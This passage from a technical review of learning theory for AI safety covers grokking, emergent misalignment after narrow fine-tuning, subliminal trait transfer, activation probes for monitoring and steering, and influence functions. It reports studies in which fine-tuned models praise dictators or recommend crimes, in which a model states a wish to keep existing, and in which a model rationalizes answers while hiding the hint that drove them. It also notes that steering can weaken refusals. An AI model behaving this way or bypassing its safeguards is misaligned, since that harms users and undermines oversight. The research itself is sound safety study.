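where d is large when the inputs have many dimensions, and S depends on the noise in training, the amount of data and the width of the network. S can have one low point at Φ = 0, where the neuron ignores the feature, and another where it has learned the feature. Suppose d is 100 and the second point is higher by 0.1. The neuron is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely to ignore the feature. If more data lowers the second point by 0.2, those odds reverse. A small, smooth change in S therefore causes an abrupt change in behaviour.

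In the full model, only some neurons learn the feature at first. This shrinks the remaining error and makes the other neurons less likely to change, so both kinds coexist. For addition modulo 401, the researchers calculated that this mixed phase begins when the noise falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, with the error dropping by 30% in between. To check a second task, with a cubic target, they trained ensembles of 200 networks, which learned the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas a fixed kernel would need roughly 500,000.

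Rubin and colleagues studied networks that had finished training and varied the noise, data and width. They did not model the delay between memorizing and generalizing that made grokking surprising. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) mistakenly describes their result as a transition that can occur as training time increases, and uses it to support claims about jumps during the training of language models.

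### Sudden changes in language models

The arithmetic experiments show that a new mechanism can form while training loss and test loss both stay flat, so an unchanged test score is poor evidence that nothing is changing inside a network. It is less clear whether large language models change in this way. Varma and colleagues expect a sharp jump only when a task has two distinct groups of circuits, one that forms quickly but is inefficient and one that forms slowly but is efficient, with nothing in between. Language requires many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, and their many small transitions could add up to a smooth curve.

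Grokking is also weaker outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced it on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only with a somewhat unusual training set-up, and the effect was usually less dramatic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents grokking as a sign that much longer training might help language models generalize when developers run out of new text. The experiments give little support for this, because the training time needed for grokking grew steeply as data became scarce, and below the critical dataset size in Varma and colleagues' theory, further training favours memorization.

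In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), Li, Fan and Zhou report the most direct test on a large model. They examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters that made roughly one pass over its training data. They counted a training text as memorized once the loss on it stayed low, and measured generalization on benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and a specialist scientific subject. When they matched groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions, accuracy on the questions jumped some time after the loss on the texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorized later, and there was no single jump across the model.

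This is weak evidence of grokking. The researchers grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and consistently, which produces a jump in each group even if overall accuracy rises smoothly. "Memorized" also means something different here, since in a single pass the loss on a text can be low before the model has trained on it.

Li and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of generalization. OLMoE sends each input through a selection of specialized subnetworks, and after the loss levelled off, similar inputs increasingly followed similar routes. Two measures of these routes had correlations with benchmark accuracy of at least 0.92 in absolute value, while the loss on held-out data tracked accuracy inconsistently. The measures need no benchmark answers, so they would be easy to monitor. However, each correlation was calculated from at most ten versions of one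 model, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

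## Fine-tuning experiments on how misalignment spreads

Most of the grokking experiments began with random weights. Developers of language models also fine-tune, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, specialized dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when answering questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

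*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the team had selected, and 6% on 48 that it had registered in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

Before publishing, the team surveyed experts, who failed to predict the result. As in CoinRun, the training data fit more than one behaviour. They show how the model should write code but not how it should behave elsewhere, so they would also fit a model that writes insecure code and is otherwise unchanged. Something about training favours the broader change in behaviour.

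Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made the effect easier to study in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. The best open model trained on insecure code had given misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent answers 33% of the time. They instead trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips on extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. Of the sports model's misaligned answers, 90% were not about sport.

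The experiments mostly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that are added to them. This restriction might have caused the misalignment, so the researchers also fine-tuned all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then gave misaligned answers up to 36% of the time.

### Training a narrowly misaligned model

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why training prefers the general solution. The study needed a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not produce one. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, and when the share was much smaller, it learned neither bad medical advice nor broad misalignment well.

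They succeeded by adding a penalty that grew as the model's predictions on questions outside medicine moved away from the original model's. The penalty was based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The table gives the rates from their initial experiments.

| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
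| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| The same, diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

With a weaker penalty, the model's misalignment could look narrow because its general answers were fine, but broad misalignment returned when the researchers scaled up the change that training had made. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with three common remedies, including dilution and later fine-tuning on good examples. The treated models could pass standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger, such as features resembling the training data.

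Soligo and colleagues then compared narrow and general solutions in three set-ups. One used a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the activations in one layer. The other two used LoRA adapters, one of rank 1 and one of rank 32. A higher rank allows a more complicated change.

They call a solution efficient if it reaches a low loss with a small parameter norm. To measure this, they rescaled each learned change to a range of sizes and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each size. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

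To measure stability, they replaced the learned parameters x with

√(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is noise at right angles to x. With ε = 0.6, for example, this keeps 0.8 of the learned change and adds 0.6 of the noise. In every set-up and at every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. When they took a narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and kept training, the model became broadly misaligned.

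In these results, the general solution fitted the training data better, so minimizing the loss would be enough to favour it. No inductive bias is needed to choose between equally good solutions. The remaining question is why being broadly harmful should help a model imitate bad medical advice.

One of the researchers guessed that the narrow model has a higher loss because it has to recognize that a question is medical before it misbehaves, and rare failures to do so raise the average loss sharply. Suppose the general model gives each training answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The narrow model gives 0.6 in 19 cases out of 20, but in the other case it misses the medical context and gives 0.001. Its average loss is 0.83, despite doing better in the 19 cases. A reader objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and the researcher had not yet tested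 the idea.

Researchers have not searched widely for other solutions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. No run had clearly better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues, but changing the schedule is a weak way to look for a solution that otherwise required a strong penalty.

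### Norm and flatness

Both measures closely resemble quantities in learning theory. Efficiency is nearly the same as the quantity of that name that Varma and colleagues used to explain grokking. The important difference is that Soligo and colleagues measured the size of the change from a pretrained model, so a solution is efficient if pretraining has already built most of it. The minimum-norm results for linear models instead measure distance from zero and involve no earlier learning.

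Stability resembles flatness, the opposite of sharpness. Theorists often describe a solution's sharpness by its largest curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes in the direction where it changes fastest. Gradient descent cannot settle in a solution that is too sharp for its step size. Suppose the loss along some direction is ½hw², where h is the curvature and w is the displacement from the solution. A step of size 0.1 then multiplies w by 1 − 0.1h. With h = 5, each step halves w, but with h = 30, each step doubles its size and changes its sign, so the weights move away from the solution.

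Whether flatness makes a model generalize well is less clear, and *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) cites evidence that the two are not directly related. One difficulty is that the same function can be sharp or flat depending on how the weights express it. A model that predicts uvx computes the same function with (u, v) = (1, 1) as with (10, 0.1). If it has to predict 1 for x = 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the largest curvature is u² + v², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. The squared norm of the weights is also u² + v², so it too can change when the function doesn't. LoRA allows this kind of rescaling because it multiplies two matrices. But Soligo and colleagues got the same result with a steering vector, which doesn't allow it, so rescaling can't be the whole explanation.

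*Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) distinguishes flatness, which describes the weights, from simplicity bias, which usually describes the features a network learns, and raises the question of when one implies the other. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025) partly links the two by proving that stability leads SGD to favour solutions based on features that many examples share over solutions that memorize individual ones. In emergent misalignment, this preference does not determine whether a model learns the narrow or the general solution, because the training examples all share both harmfulness and the more specific feature "harmful medical advice".

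Nadaf tested for an extreme form of flatness, in which the loss rises more slowly than quadratically. Such directions matter most in singular learning theory. Along the weight directions he associated with misalignment, the loss rose at the ordinary quadratic rate, with a measured exponent of 2.00. His method correctly returned an exponent of 4.00 on an artificial test case. The total curvature was about seven times that of random directions. This doesn't contradict the stability result, which concerns how noise affects a learned solution's loss on medical data. It fits another finding by Soligo and colleagues, that the general solution has more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text.

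Soligo and colleagues present their work as a case study of inductive biases, but they had no theorem to predict which solution the model would learn. Their method is a clear advance on the arguments about scheming, which rest on goal lengths that nobody has measured, because they trained both candidate solutions and measured them in the same model.

### How general is the general solution?

Soligo and colleagues also reported that models trained on different harmful datasets converge on the same internal direction for misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this holds only for similar datasets. The directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Removing a medically trained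 model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing an insecure-code model's direction from it raised its misalignment to 15.28%.

They argue that the training data can be used to predict how misalignment spreads. They took 822 ordinary chatbot prompts and measured how far the original model's activations on each prompt were from its average activations on the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Averaging prompts in groups of up to 20 and reporting the best layer probably both made this correlation stronger. Distance did not predict how answers changed when the researchers paraphrased a question or added a random word fragment to its end.

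Of the results here, this one is still the closest to a forecast. It resembles kernel theory, which also relies on how similar two inputs are to the network. The result also accounts for some effects of format, such as why training data written as requests for advice caused much more misalignment than data with the same content written as code.

Nadaf's experiments support the idea that a shared structure exists before fine-tuning. He ran identical responses through a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. The differences overlapped strongly across four subjects, including code. When he removed the directions of these differences from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while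 removing random directions had no effect. Adding the difference directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the result does not show that the directions affect only the broad behaviour. His models also did not reproduce the difference Betley and colleagues found between insecure code and the educational version. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. He detected the expected difference in the first training step, but it was only about 7% as large as an effect that both datasets shared.

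Training data can have this effect without being harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. As the mathematical answers became more obviously wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The researchers attribute this to the model asserting things it represents as false.

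To test the idea, they taught a model 12 false facts in two ways. For each fact, one set of training texts came from a model told to assert the falsehood, and the other described a coherent world in which it was true. The second method caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts and tended to make the model believe them more. The two sets also differ in wording, so belief may not be the only cause of the difference in misalignment. Content filters flagged almost no texts in either set.

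Measurement is a further problem because "generally misaligned" covers several different outcomes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, from 0 for no change to 1 for the worst possible result. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, whose score may be so low because LoRA reached only part of its unusual architecture. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

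Some reports that misalignment can be quickly reversed were also misleading. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first found that 40 examples of good financial advice realigned a model and made it resistant to further bad data. The good answers were longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the resistance disappeared. Sudden turns in the LoRA weights, which earlier work had treated as a sign of a phase transition, did not consistently match changes in behaviour. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, call for clearer definitions and better causal tests in this research.

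### Traits in unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues, including Betley, described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on outputs that seem unrelated to that trait. For example, when a teacher with a preference for cats generates sequences of numbers, a student trained on those numbers develops the same preference. If misalignment spreads the same way, filtering harmful content out of the training data won't stop it.

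A version with handwritten digits makes the effect easier to analyse. A small network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights and learns to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this experiment 100 times. The students classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, although they had never trained on a digit or a label.

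Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. The core of the proof is short if the student minimizes squared error. Let f(θ) be the list of outputs the student has to match, and let teacher and student both start with the weights θ₀. The teacher's training moves its weights by a small step D. The Jacobian J is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight, so the teacher's outputs change by approximately JD.

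The student's loss is ½|f(θ) − f(θ₀ + D)|². At the starting weights, its gradient is approximately −JᵀJD, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. A gradient descent step of size η therefore moves the student by

ηJᵀJD

The inner product of this step with the teacher's is

D · (ηJᵀJD) = η|JD|² ≥ 0

The student's first step therefore never points away from the teacher's. The product is zero only if the teacher's step leaves the matched outputs unchanged to this approximation. If D was a gradient descent step of size α on the teacher's task, the student's step changes the loss on that task by about −(η/α)|JD|², which is never positive, whatever inputs the student trains on.

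In the two-weight model, suppose teacher and student both start at (0, 0). The teacher trains on the input (3, 1) and moves to (0.3, 0.1), which raises its prediction for that input from 0 to 1. The student trains only on the input (1, 2), for which the teacher now predicts 0.5. Gradient descent moves the student to (0.1, 0.2) to match that prediction. The student then predicts 0.5 for (3, 1), so it has acquired half of the teacher's change in prediction without training on that input. A student that starts at (1, 0) moves by (−0.1, −0.2) instead, against the teacher's step, which is why the theorem requires a shared starting point.

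The proof covers only one small step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that it guarantees nothing about a whole training run, in which the teacher may move far from where it started. Kitkana and Arora checked the later steps in the digit experiment. The student's gradient pointed in a direction that helped with digits on 78% of steps, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. When they removed the helpful component from each step, the students matched the extra outputs as well as before, but their accuracy on digits fell to chance (10%), so the tiny, persistent alignment had evidently been enough for them to learn the digits.

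### A kernel between two tasks

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying et al., September 2026) restates the effect in terms of the neural tangent kernel. Its version of the kernel connects different outputs as well as different inputs. In the digit experiment, this kernel is a matrix K that links the ten class outputs on a digit to the extra outputs on a noise image.

If e is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its class outputs, a teacher step on the digit changes the extra outputs on the noise image in proportion to −Kᵀe. When the student matches that change, its class outputs on the digit change in proportion to −KKᵀe. The same kernel is applied twice, once in each direction, so the student's change can't oppose the teacher's original correction. In the two-weight example, K is the inner product of (3, 1) and (1, 2), which is 5 in both directions.

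In the formula, the rank of K cannot exceed the number of extra outputs, so having very few should limit the transfer. As this number grew from 1 to 10 in the experiments, accuracy rose sharply and then levelled off somewhere between 5 and 10. The transfer also has to pass through the layers that the two sets of outputs share. Students reached 75% accuracy normally and 73% when only the shared layers could change, but stayed at chance when those layers were frozen or when the student started from different weights.

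Li, Ying and colleagues cite and extend Jacot and colleagues' theory, a mainstream result, to explain a finding from alignment research. Most of what they explain was already known, so their work is weaker evidence than the advance predictions in the grokking work. Their argument also assumes that interference from other training examples roughly averages out over many steps.

The explanation fits language models less closely. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training students on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred cats raised the share of their answers naming the cat as their favourite animal from 3% to 91%. The researchers expected varied, unstructured text to transfer the preference best because it activates more of the network. Medical text did produce a lower share, 34%, as expected, but random gibberish reached only 63%, and it is hard to see why numbers would be more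 varied than gibberish.

Other experiments suggest that the theorem is not the main explanation in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found the effect in three models trained with LoRA and the Adam optimizer, but not when all the weights were trained. Plain SGD reached a similarly low loss without transferring the preference. The theorem concerns ordinary gradient descent on all the weights, the conditions under which the effect did not appear. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) adds that the effect weakens or disappears when the system prompt, the standing instruction given to a model, differs between training and testing. Emergent misalignment has persisted under full fine-tuning, so on present evidence it is more robust than subliminal learning.

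### Teaching good behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested several ways to make good behaviour spread as readily as bad behaviour does, using older Claude models (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026). Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own misconduct in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about well-behaved AIs, also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits.

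This is the same method that revealed emergent misalignment, in which researchers changed the training data and observed how far the new behaviour spread. The results so far do not provide a reliable training method. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts. In the experiments with bad medical advice, by contrast, training needed a special penalty to reach the narrow solution. Researchers could in principle use Soligo and colleagues' measures of efficiency and stability to test whether the reverse holds for good character, by comparing a model that behaves well only in familiar contexts with one that behaves well generally.

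## Monitoring, steering and data-attribution tools built from theory

The fine-tuning experiments raise the practical problems of detecting what a model represents while it works and finding the training examples that made it behave as it does. Researchers have used mathematical theory to build tools for both. Mikhail Belkin, lead author of the 2018 paper on double descent, and his colleagues developed a method for reading concepts from a language model's activations. The main tool for tracing behaviour back to training data is the influence function, which statisticians devised decades ago.

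### Which inputs a predictor responds to

The neural tangent kernel is based on how a network's output changes with its weights. Belkin's group instead looks at how the output changes with the input. For a predictor f and n inputs, the average gradient outer product (AGOP) is

G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) lists how fast the output changes as each entry of the input changes. Multiplying it by its transpose gives a matrix of the products of every pair of entries. Small changes to the input affect the output most along the eigenvectors of G with the largest eigenvalues.

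For example, let f(x) = x₁x₂, where each input is +1 or −1 and f ignores a third input, x₃. The gradient is (x₂, x₁, 0), which averages to zero over all input combinations. A linear model fitted to these points gives every input zero weight, because x₁ or x₂ alone gives no information about the output. The diagonal of G, however, averages the squares of the gradient's entries, which do not cancel. G has 1, 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it correctly identifies the two inputs that matter.

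*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to statistical work from 1989, before modern neural networks.

### The neural feature ansatz

Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Daniel Beaglehole, Belkin and a colleague connected this matrix to feature learning in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). They proposed that each layer of a trained network amplifies the directions to which the network's output is most sensitive. For a layer with weights W, the neural feature ansatz is

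WᵀW ∝ G^α

Here G is the AGOP with respect to the layer's input, and α is a positive exponent, often ½. The left side measures how much the layer amplifies each direction v, because vᵀWᵀWv is the squared length of Wv. An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer. The researchers proved this ansatz in several special settings, sometimes with an extra assumption about the gradients. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports that in practice the two sides typically match closely but not perfectly.

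The guess is exactly right for some linear networks. Suppose a three-layer network keeps two inputs separate, and each layer multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 1. The whole network multiplies them by 8 and 1, so G has 64 and 1 on its diagonal. The first layer's WᵀW has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, which are the cube roots of 64 and 1. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that α = 1/L for linear networks with L layers that start with balanced weights. With unbalanced starting weights, the relation emerges over time if training includes weight decay. They also constructed nonlinear networks that fit their training data as closely as one likes but violate the ansatz.

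Belkin has since helped to develop a replacement. Adserà, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *FACT*, describe the ansatz as lacking a theoretical basis and derive an alternative from the fact that the gradient of the loss is zero once training has converged. With weight decay of strength λ, this condition gives

λW = −(1/n) Σ gᵢhᵢᵀ

where hᵢ is the layer's input for example i and gᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the layer's output. Multiplying both sides by Wᵀ and dividing by λ gives

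WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ (Wᵀgᵢ)hᵢᵀ

Wᵀgᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, so the formula still involves sensitivity to the input, but it is exact. With one weight, one example (input 1, label 1), half the squared error as the loss and λ = 0.25, training ends at w = 0.8. The right side is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, which equals w². Adserà and colleagues report that their formula matches learned features better than the ansatz does and explains why the ansatz usually holds.

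### Fit, measure, reweight, repeat

The recursive feature machine (RFM) turns the ansatz into an algorithm. It gives feature learning to kernel methods, which otherwise keep the same measure of similarity throughout. The version used on language models measures the similarity of two inputs x and z by

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

where L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance and M determines how much each direction counts. The algorithm has three steps:

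1. Start with M as the identity matrix, so that every direction counts equally, and fit a kernel regression to the labels.
2. Compute the AGOP of the fitted predictor.
3. Use the AGOP as the new M and fit again, typically for a handful of rounds.

Suppose L = 1 and two pairs of inputs each differ by 1, one pair along a relevant direction and the other along an irrelevant one. At first both pairs have a similarity of e⁻¹, or 0.37. If the AGOP assigns 4 to the relevant direction and 0.01 to the irrelevant one, the similarities become e⁻² = 0.14 and e⁻⁰·¹ = 0.90. The irrelevant difference now has little effect on the prediction. This reweighting is enough for RFMs to show grokking on modular arithmetic, although they are not neural networks.

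The algorithm does not depend on the ansatz being true, because it computes the AGOP directly from its own predictor. The counterexamples therefore weaken RFMs as an explanation of neural networks but not as tools. Cheng and colleagues show that with a linear predictor, the procedure is a form of iteratively reweighted least squares, an established statistical method. In their idealized setting, the first update finds the relevant directions and later updates only adjust their weights. The error caused by limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and does not build up over successive updates. Cheng and colleagues have not extended these guarantees to the nonlinear RFMs that researchers apply to language models.

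### Detecting hallucinations and harmful text

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used RFMs as probes, which are small predictors that take a model's activations as input. They ran labelled prompts through a language model, recorded the last token's activations at every layer, and trained an RFM on each layer to predict whether a concept was present. They took the leading eigenvectors of each RFM's AGOP as that layer's concept vectors. A final predictor combined the activations' components along these vectors from all layers.

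The table compares the best method that used an RFM at some stage with the best activation-based method that did not, and with GPT-4o prompted to judge the text. The first three rows give accuracy, with activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The other rows give F1 scores, with activations from Llama-3.3-70B. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | With RFM | Without RFM | GPT-4o |
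|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (hallucinated answers) | 93.8% | 93.5% | 65.2% |
| FAVA (hallucinated passages) | 68.4% | 66.1% | 66.9% |
| HaluEval-Wild (types of risky query) | 70.2% | 68.6% | 46.2% |
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | 0.850 | 0.825 | 0.127 |
| ToxicChat (toxic prompts) | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.544 |
| TruthGen (untruthful answers) | 0.909 | 0.907 | 0.899 |

Training any reasonable probe on activations gives most of the advantage over GPT-4o. RFMs add zero to three points, often less than the variation between random splits of the data. The comparison with GPT-4o is also uneven, because the HaluEval probes were trained on 12,051 labelled examples while GPT-4o had only its instructions.

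The study appeared in *Science* in February 2026, retitled *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the published version covers 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and places, and uses open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. Finding a concept and steering towards it required fewer than 500 training examples and took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

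### Steering with the same directions

Concept vectors can also steer a model's output. Adding one to the model's activations makes the concept more prominent, and subtracting it makes the concept less prominent. The team used steering to improve translation between programming languages, but also found that it could weaken a model's refusals. Anyone who can modify a model's activations could therefore use steering to undermine the model's safeguards.

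Surprisingly, the same vector works for both detection and steering. A direction that easily separates two groups of activations can differ from the direction that turns members of one group into members of the other. Beaglehole and colleagues call the link between detection and steering a fundamental open question. The AGOP identifies directions to which a probe is sensitive, but its definition does not imply that the language model itself will respond to them in a useful way.

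Later work suggests that other choices matter more than the RFM. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested the same 512 concepts and varied which of the prompt's last few formatting tokens supplied the activations. For fears, changing the token alone moved the success rate from about 10% to 75%. Choosing the token at each layer that attended most to the words introducing the concept raised overall success on Llama-3.1-8B from 49.3% to 78.2%. Linear regression, logistic regression and two simpler methods improved by similar amounts.

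*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of finding the steering vector on 11 tasks and four models. With a fixed steering strength, average success was 66% for RFMs, 68% for logistic regression and 67% for the simple difference between the two groups' mean activations. When the strength adapted to the context, the averages rose to 79%, 76% and 76%. RFMs then had a small advantage, but adapting the strength helped far more. On a separate benchmark, *AxBench*, ordinary prompting steered models better than every method that worked on their internal representations.

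### Where a nonlinear probe helps

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) make the best case for RFMs as monitors in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They gave three open models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option, such as a remark that an expert had chosen it. Sometimes a model switched to the hinted answer and then wrote reasoning that never mentioned the hint. The RFM probe had to distinguish these cases from ones where the model would have given the same answer without a hint.

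A probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, a small model that read the full text, and a probe applied before the model wrote any reasoning did about as well. RFMs beat linear probes in most comparisons, most clearly before the reasoning began, though linear probes did better on Llama afterwards. A nonlinear method could plausibly help here because whether a hint changes an answer depends on the combination of the hint and what the model would otherwise have said, much as x₁x₂ depends on both its inputs together.

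An outside group got the opposite result on an easier problem. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, tested whether probes could identify sentences about environmental, social or governance issues in company reports and news. Linear probes were more accurate than RFM concept vectors in every comparison. On social issues, the best score was 92.2% for linear probes and 86.8% for RFM. Part of the gap may exist because the linear method learned how to combine the layers, while the RFM scores were simple averages across layers.

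Accuracy can also be high because the test is easy. Hsu and colleagues found that RFM directions detected concepts with 98–99% accuracy at the best layer, but random directions reached 85–96%. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* identifies a more serious problem for safety monitoring. Its probes identified the subject area of a prompt almost perfectly, but predicted a model's future behaviour only 5.1 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the more common outcome. They also generally failed to transfer from one subject area to another. A monitor can therefore detect situations in which models tend to misbehave without detecting that this model is about to misbehave.

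The studies of RFMs on language models come from universities, and UC San Diego notes that the team could not test closed models such as Claude. Developers also use activation probes. Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that it had deployed them in Gemini to detect misuse, but it used designs other than RFMs. Simple probes are also common in safety research. In *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, one of the three most effective methods averaged the activations over all tokens and applied logistic regression. The theory of feature learning supplied one probe design, which seems to help when a concept depends on several directions together, but probing for concepts did not need that theory.

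### Removing one training example

Probes examine a model after training. Researchers use data attribution to find which training examples caused a particular output. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. This takes far too much compute for a large model, so researchers estimate the result with an influence function.

Suppose training minimizes the average loss over n examples and ends at the weights θ. If we give an example z slightly more weight, by adding ε times its loss to the average, the minimum moves. To first order, the rate at which the weights change with ε is

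−H⁻¹∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. The loss on a query q, such as an output we want to explain, therefore changes at the rate

−∇L(q)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z)

Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. Dropping H⁻¹ leaves minus the inner product of two gradients, which describes the effect of a single training step on z, as in neural tangent kernel theory. H⁻¹ accounts for how the rest of the data limits the change.

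The formula comes from robust statistics, where Frank Hampel introduced the influence function in the late 1960s and early 1970s to study how much one bad observation can distort an estimate. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 have a mean of 4. The mean minimizes the average of ½(θ − z)², for which H is 1 and the gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will lower the mean by 6/4 = 1.5, to 2.5, but the mean actually falls to 2. The prediction is off because removing a quarter of the data is a large change. This source of error is negligible when removing one example among millions.

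Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions to modern machine learning in 2017. Neural networks break the method's assumptions, since training rarely reaches an exact minimum and the Hessian often has no inverse, for reasons that singular learning theory studies. A common fix is to add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal. Roger Grosse and coauthors later found that the estimates can differ considerably from the effect of retraining. They are closer to the effect of adjusting the trained model while keeping it near its current weights and predictions.

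### Influence functions at Anthropic

In 2023, Grosse, an optimization researcher at the University of Toronto, and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model's Hessian has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so they replaced it with an approximation that Grosse and James Martens had developed to speed up training. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the Hessian has a trillion entries, whereas the approximation mainly needs two tables of a million entries each, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs.

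When a small model said that it wanted to continue existing, the training texts that most influenced its answer mostly shared phrases with it. For the largest model, the most influential texts shared themes with the answer, such as survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AI. This suggests that the larger model was generalizing from abstract patterns in its data. Generalization was also limited in that a text's influence fell to nearly zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the query.

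Simpler methods are enough for some questions about training data but not others. In 2022, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues found that BM25, a standard keyword search, was better than gradient-based methods at finding the training texts that stated a fact. Google researchers found the same in a 2024 study, but also found that a gradient-based method was better at identifying texts that changed the model's predictions. Keyword search cannot explain why a model expresses a wish to survive if no single text contains the answer. The Anthropic team used both approaches, narrowing the pool of candidate texts by keyword matching before computing influences.

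### TRAK and newer methods

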